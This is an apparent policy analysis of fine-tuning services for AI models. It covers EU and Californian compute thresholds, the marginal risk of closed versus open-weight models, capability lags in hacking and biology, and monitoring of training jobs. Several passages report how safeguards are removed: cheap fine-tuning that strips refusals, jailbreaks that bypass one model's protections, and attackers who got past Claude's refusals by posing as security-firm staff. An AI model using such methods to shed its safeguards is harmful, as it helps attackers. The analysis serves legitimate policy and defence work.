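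These developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for openly released models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

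A customer who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 set an indicative threshold for when this happens, which is that the modification uses more than one third of the computing that went into training the original model. The new provider's duties cover the modification, and they include the duties for models with systemic risk if the original model posed such risk.

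A common estimate for the computing in a training run is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model actually uses for each token, which in many large models is a small share of the total. Take a customer who trains a model with 17 billion active parameters on one billion tokens:

6 × 17,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = about 1.0 × 10^20 operations

If the original training took 10^25 operations, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24, about 33,000 times as much. In reward-based training the model also has to generate the attempts, which takes about two more operations per active parameter for each token. This raises the total to 1.4 × 10^20, still about 24,000 times below the threshold. To cross it, the customer would have to train on roughly 33 trillion tokens, about as much text as developers use for the whole main training of a large model.

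Even a major developer's reward-based training may not reach that level. Inkling 2 Small's reward-based stage ran for nine days on 2,048 processors. If each processor performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the stage used about 6 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the threshold in the example.

Almost no customer of a training service therefore counts as a model provider under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The original developer remains responsible for the original model. A company that trains other developers' models for its customers does not take on those developers' duties merely by running the machines, so there may be no one with a provider's duties for the modified version. The customer can still have other obligations under the Act, for instance when using the model in a product classed as high-risk, and ordinary criminal law applies to everyone.

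Contracts fill part of the gap by making the customer responsible. Tinker's terms require customers to promise that their training and the resulting models will comply with the law, and to cover the company's losses if their use leads to legal claims. This gives the company some protection, but it doesn't help a victim if the customer has no money or can't be found.

The threshold makes sense because it keeps the paperwork required of a large AI developer from falling on a small business that trains a model to sort invoices. But it is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals can cost $20. A threshold low enough to cover a $20 job would also cover nearly every legitimate customer. Rules aimed at misuse would have to depend on what a job changes in the model, which audits and release tests try to measure.

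### The code of practice and American state laws

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI and Amazon. Under its safety chapter, developers of models with systemic risk should use safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them, including by further training. How strong the safeguards must be depends partly on how the developer releases the model. The code lists gradual release to vetted users as a possible safeguard.

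A signatory that offers training access to such a model therefore has to consider harmful training in its risk assessment. The code doesn't require identity documents, specify a particular test of the finished model or set an acceptable rate of false alarms. It also has little effect on a service that trains smaller open-weight models, because its safety chapter doesn't cover them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets an even higher computing threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. The total includes any further training that a developer itself adds to an earlier model. The customer in the example would use about a millionth of that amount. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic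 risks. The law does not require a training service to inspect its customers' jobs.

The state is still working out how to apply these requirements. In September 2026, Rob Reich of Stanford HAI and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, advised its technology department on how to do so. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, similarly imposes duties on the developers of the largest models. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

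Stanford HAI's 2024 brief argued that letting customers train a closed model makes it nearly as risky as an open one, and that for both kinds policymakers should concentrate on how people use models, sharing information and reducing risks. The laws in Europe and California instead start with the size of the original training run, which regulators can establish much more easily than what thousands of customers later do with the model.

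### What the companies have promised

Some developers' own policies deal with customer training more directly. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, opening a model to fine-tuning can require a new safety review if the earlier assessment no longer fits. This review happens once, before the company offers access, so it can't replace checks on individual training jobs. But it can keep a model out of the service if harmful training would make the model too dangerous.

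Thinking Machines Lab did a comparable test before it published Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and measured their abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, among other areas. These versions offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models provided. The company concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk, but acknowledged that this could change as its models get closer to the frontier.

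For more capable models, the company proposes to widen access in stages, giving training access to vetted defenders before the general public. It has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage or what should halt the process. It says it will publish a more detailed framework covering tests, access criteria and conditions for stopping.

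## Compared with training an open-weight model on one's own machines

A provider's checks achieve little if the people it turns away can get the same result elsewhere. Marginal risk takes this into account:

marginal risk of a service = expected harm with the service − expected harm without it

The second term, the harm people would cause without the service, isn't zero because wrongdoers already have other tools. If people would cause 100 units of harm without the service and 103 with it, its marginal risk is 3 units, even if they cause much more than 3 units through the service. The marginal risk can be negative if the service draws wrongdoers away from methods that nobody supervises.

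Some wrongdoers would have obtained a harmful model without the service. For them, the service adds only the harm that comes from its advantages, such as a stronger model or a smaller chance of discovery. Others would have given up without the service, so all the harm they do with it is additional.

### Four ways to get a specialised model

This comparison uses the prices given earlier and the same assumed rent of $3 an hour per processor.

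| Route | Cost | Skill needed | Starting model | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service on a closed model | $100 an hour (OpenAI, 2025) or $100,000 a year (Nova Forge) | Tasks and a grader | Closed models that the developer opens to training | Customer's details, tasks, often the grader, later requests |
| Service on an open-weight model | About $800 for 10,000 short problems | Tasks, a grader and often a short program | Open-weight models on the service | Account, payment, attempts and scores, until a download |
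| Rented processors with free software | A few dollars for a small model, thousands for a large one | The same, plus running the machines and software | Any open-weight model | Account and payment, but usually not the content |
| Ready-made model without refusals | Little or nothing, plus running costs | Running a model | Open-weight models that someone has already altered | Perhaps a record of the download |

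How much a service saves depends mostly on the model's size, so it removes a real barrier to training a large model but hardly any to training a small one. Feng and colleagues removed refusals from small models in less than an hour on two processors, which would cost at most $6 to rent. Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion parameters, needs about 15 processors just to hold it in memory, and renting them costs $45 an hour. At that rate, a day and a half of setup and debugging would cost about $1,600, twice the price of the whole example run on Tinker.

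The ready-made model is the easiest to get, but it has no new skills and only refuses less often. In OpenAI's worst-case study, the drop in refusals accounted for most of the change in biology results.

A wrongdoer may not need an altered model for hacking. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude.

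Such models are also cheap to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 at list prices with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The traces matter most to people who fear being identified. A company that rents out processors knows who paid, but it normally has no reason to look at what they compute. Someone who owns the processors leaves no such record. Wrongdoers therefore have good reasons to avoid training services if they are careful and skilled, and to use them if they are unskilled.

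### When a closed model adds the most

Only a service on a closed model can offer a better starting model than anyone can download. How much better depends on the task, as CAISI's results from July 2026 show:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| Hacking contests (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
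| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 83.0 |

The closed models' lead was much larger in hacking and programming than in science. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

If a developer had let customers train one of those leading models, a customer who removed its refusals might have gained an ability they could not have gotten any other way. Training Kimi K3 on private machines would probably not have closed the gap with the leading model, since even Cognition's extensive training of Kimi K3 for programming added only about five points per test. On science questions, the leading model would have given the customer much less of an advantage over a free download.

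Stanford HAI judged a trainable closed model nearly as risky as an open one, based on how easily training removes refusals. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20, had overridden many of its safeguards. If the closed model is also far more capable, training access could make it riskier than any open-weight model.

Other safeguards, such as separate programs that check requests and answers, reduce this risk. Retraining the model doesn't remove them, and they can keep working as long as the model stays on the provider's machines. CAISI tested the closed models with these system-level safeguards switched off.

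Timing matters too, because developers don't always offer training on a new model at once:

head start from the service = lag of open-weight models − delay before the developer offers training

If open-weight models are five months behind and the developer waits six months, the service gives a wrongdoer no head start at all.

Open-weight models can quickly catch up with the model a training service offers. Three months after OpenAI opened reward-based training of o4-mini to customers, it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which did about as well as o4-mini in biology once neither model refused. By June 2026, o4-mini was still the only model generally available for this training, but anyone could download GLM-5.2, whose overall ability CAISI compares to that of GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model. In the service's last months, wrongdoers could therefore download a stronger starting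 model for free than the one it offered.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first date on which a closed model reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for general ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises a similar Epoch AI index for hacking. The newest hacking results come from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December.

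| Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Raschka, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |
| General (Raschka, December) | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 6 months |
| General (CAISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Hacking (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.5, depending on the test | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Mantell and Stewart, October) | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
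| Hacking (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The figures depend partly on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its parameters on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared in between. They also cover only models that the public can use, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

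There is little sign that the general lag is about to disappear. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted this because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of three months on a related index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla.

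In hacking, the lag shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, and has since stayed about the same. AISI's July tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because the institute did not tune its setup for them. Epoch AI's index is also imperfect, because it bases some models' scores on only a few tests.

AISI's December results suggest how capable downloadable models now are. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos 5 did so in two. That difference is too small to rank them. Each successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. The networks had no human defenders, and neither model got through the hardest one, which two newer OpenAI models have completed.

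A model can be close to the leading models in general ability and still far behind them in hacking, as Kimi K3 was. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason. A developer who distills a leading model can't copy answers that its safeguards block. Developers can also hold back a skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attacks before publishing its parameters.

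Reward-based training might undo such a reduction, because the model still has the underlying programming skills and may occasionally succeed. A service that trains the model could then matter more to a wrongdoer than the average lag suggests. Testing this would require training the reduced model on the missing skill and measuring how quickly the skill returns.

The evidence on biology is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but did not check whether the answers were right. Neither result shows how much the model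 would help someone in a laboratory.

If open-weight models catch up with closed ones, a training service on a closed model will offer no better starting point, only whatever convenience it adds, and wrongdoers will have little reason to accept its supervision. If open-weight models fall further behind, access to training on the leading closed models will become more dangerous.

The difference in ability between closed and open-weight models can also grow while the lag in time stays the same. If closed models start to improve twice as fast, a five-month lag will cover twice as much progress. Open-weight models will keep improving too. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to reach the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

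### Two accounts of how abilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better processors and algorithms, which lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. The access effect is that more groups can afford to reach that level. The performance effect is that everyone can get better performance from the same budget.

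If efficiency doubles, an ability that cost $2 million to train now costs $1 million, so more groups can afford it. A company that spends $1 billion gets what used to cost $2 billion, and stays far ahead. Heim and Pilz conclude that falling costs let more groups reproduce existing abilities while helping the largest investors keep their lead.

Training services are a good example of the access effect. They let more people specialise a model, but their customers still lack what the leading developers have, because those developers also benefit from cheaper training and spend far more on it. The leaders will therefore usually discover a new dangerous ability first, and can test for it before a service makes it cheap to reproduce. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare defences for when dangerous abilities are widely available.

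However, the lead held by the best models protects against misuse only if someone uses those models for defence. A wrongdoer needs only the level of ability that a task requires, no matter how far ahead the best models are.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that society should build defences during the time an ability takes to spread from the first developer to everyone else. AISI similarly describes this lag as preparation time for defenders.

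In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 gave everyone access to comparable skills about five months later.

After defenders find a weakness, they still have to repair it, and users have to install the repair. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the days between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers. In that time, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 of computing. If defenders spend four months of a five-month interval finding and repairing flaws, users have one month left to install the repairs.

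The consequences of this argument depend on which model the service trains. Opening a leading closed model to training can shorten the interval, because a customer who gets past the checks doesn't have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. The developer could avoid this by offering training to vetted defenders first and to everyone else once comparable open-weight models exist. A service for a model that is already public can't shorten the interval in the same way, and it can help defenders, who may want specialised models of their own. Lorica reports that Cisco, for example, trained a small security model and uses it in its products for detecting attacks.

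### Where OpenAI's customers may have gone

OpenAI's withdrawal narrowed one of the four routes, the service on a closed model, but left Amazon's Nova Forge and the other three routes open, so it only partly tests what customers do when a service closes. The public evidence is indirect. On OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer worried that the money and computing spent on a trained model would be wasted, and asked what developers would do with their budgets if newer models no longer needed training.

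OpenAI's explanation suggests that many customers would stop training. If a new general model follows instructions well enough, a better prompt can replace the trained model. Some businesses still want to train, and those in Lorica's survey mostly start from open-weight models. The coding company Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, and C3 AI has repeated its training over five generations of models. Reddit instead used Nova Forge to train a moderation model, and says the model misses fewer threats.

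These companies are probably not former OpenAI customers who had to leave. Thomson Reuters, for instance, had been working on its model for about two years. The company also still uses general models. Its own model handles only 5% to 10% of the requests in its legal assistant, CoCounsel, and the rest go to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones.

Demand for open-weight models has grown. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. That figure measures how much the models are used, not how many customers train them.

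Suppliers are responding to the demand. Amazon published the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, less than five months after shutting its own laboratory for advanced AI. According to Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, Amazon's chief executive has said that customers want a good open model they can control and that they worry about depending on China. Ergo comes with an acceptable-use policy, but Amazon can't see how people use a private copy.

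The most likely outcome is that most of OpenAI's customers stopped training and that those with a strong need moved to open-weight models, because few closed models were still available for training. Customers who went back to prompting now use a model with its refusals intact, and OpenAI can see every request. If a customer moved to Tinker, the provider can see less of what they do, and nothing they do with the model after downloading it. No provider can see what customers do on private machines.

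Wrongdoers are more likely than honest customers to have moved to open-weight models, because a better general model can replace one trained to sort invoices but not one trained to ignore its safeguards. They would also have found a stronger starting model than o4-mini. The withdrawal therefore probably made little difference to what wrongdoers could do, while providers could no longer monitor some of them.

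### Is a supervised service safer than no service?

People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some think a supervised service is safer than the alternative, because it attracts people who would otherwise train models in private, where nobody could notice them. Others think its convenience creates new users, including wrongdoers who would never have managed the training themselves. A simple formula combines the two effects:

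change in successful wrongdoers = new users × (1 − d) − switchers × d

Here d is the share of harmful jobs that the provider stops, switchers are wrongdoers who would have trained privately, and new users are wrongdoers who would not have trained a model at all. Suppose 50 people switch and the provider stops 56% of harmful jobs, the rate Egler and colleagues' auditing agent reached at a 1% false-alarm rate. The provider then stops 28 of the switchers, and the service reduces the number of successful wrongdoers as long as it attracts fewer than about 64 new users.

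This assumes that a switcher gives up when the provider stops the job. But these people could have trained a model privately, so many would do that instead. If they all do, the second term becomes zero and every new user who gets past the checks is a net addition. Supervision can then reduce harm only in other ways, such as when the provider reports users to the police or the chance of discovery deters people from trying.

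The case for supervision is stronger when a service keeps the trained model on its own machines than when it lets customers download it. If the service misses a harmful training job and the customer downloads the model, it has no later chance to catch the misuse.

The service may also attract few new users. Someone who can't set up processors for training probably can't build a good grader for laboratory biology either. Convenience is a more serious worry in hacking, where tests and tasks are easy to get. Even there, a beginner can now download a model that attacks simple networks without further training, so the service adds only the improvement over that model.

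### The record of real misuse

The best-known misuse cases from 2025 mostly involved prompting. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The group got past the model's refusals by posing as employees of a security firm. In June, the security company Cato Networks reported that criminals were selling chatbots called WormGPT that ran on two existing models, Grok and Mixtral. Cato thought the sellers had changed the models' instructions and possibly trained the models further on criminal material. As far as the reports show, neither case involved reward-based training.

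Events in 2026 are harder to interpret. A few weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that the free release of a model like Mythos would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. More reports of hacks followed, along with a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it.

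Lambert replied to critics that a harmful attack needs several things to go right. In the Firefox case, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a website set up for the attack. Critics can answer that AI agents increasingly carry out the other steps too, as the simulated networks show.

We can't tell from the October wave what method offenders use. Many disclosures come from defenders who found a weakness and repaired it, so a rise can mean that the defence is working. Reports of hacks usually describe the damage and how the attacker got in, but they seldom establish whether the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight one or no AI at all. Whether the attacker trained a model is even harder to detect from outside.

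Each kind of threat report leaves out some misuse. An AI company can see misuse of its own models, so its reports will contain many cases of prompting and few of private training. A security firm examines the malicious program or message, which looks much the same whether a general or a specialized model wrote it. Police learn about a model mainly when they seize a computer, which can be years after the crime. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and may prefer those in which their monitoring worked.

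A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence. If outsiders have a 5% chance of learning about any given case, they will miss all of ten real cases about 60% of the time.

Even so, few offenders are likely to use reward-based training, because prompting takes minutes and some strong open-weight models don't refuse harmful requests. Training is mainly useful when general models fail at a task the offender can score, such as getting malware past a particular security product, which the Outflank researcher's model sometimes did. Providers of training services could make the record less one-sided by publishing how many jobs they stop and what customers were trying to train.
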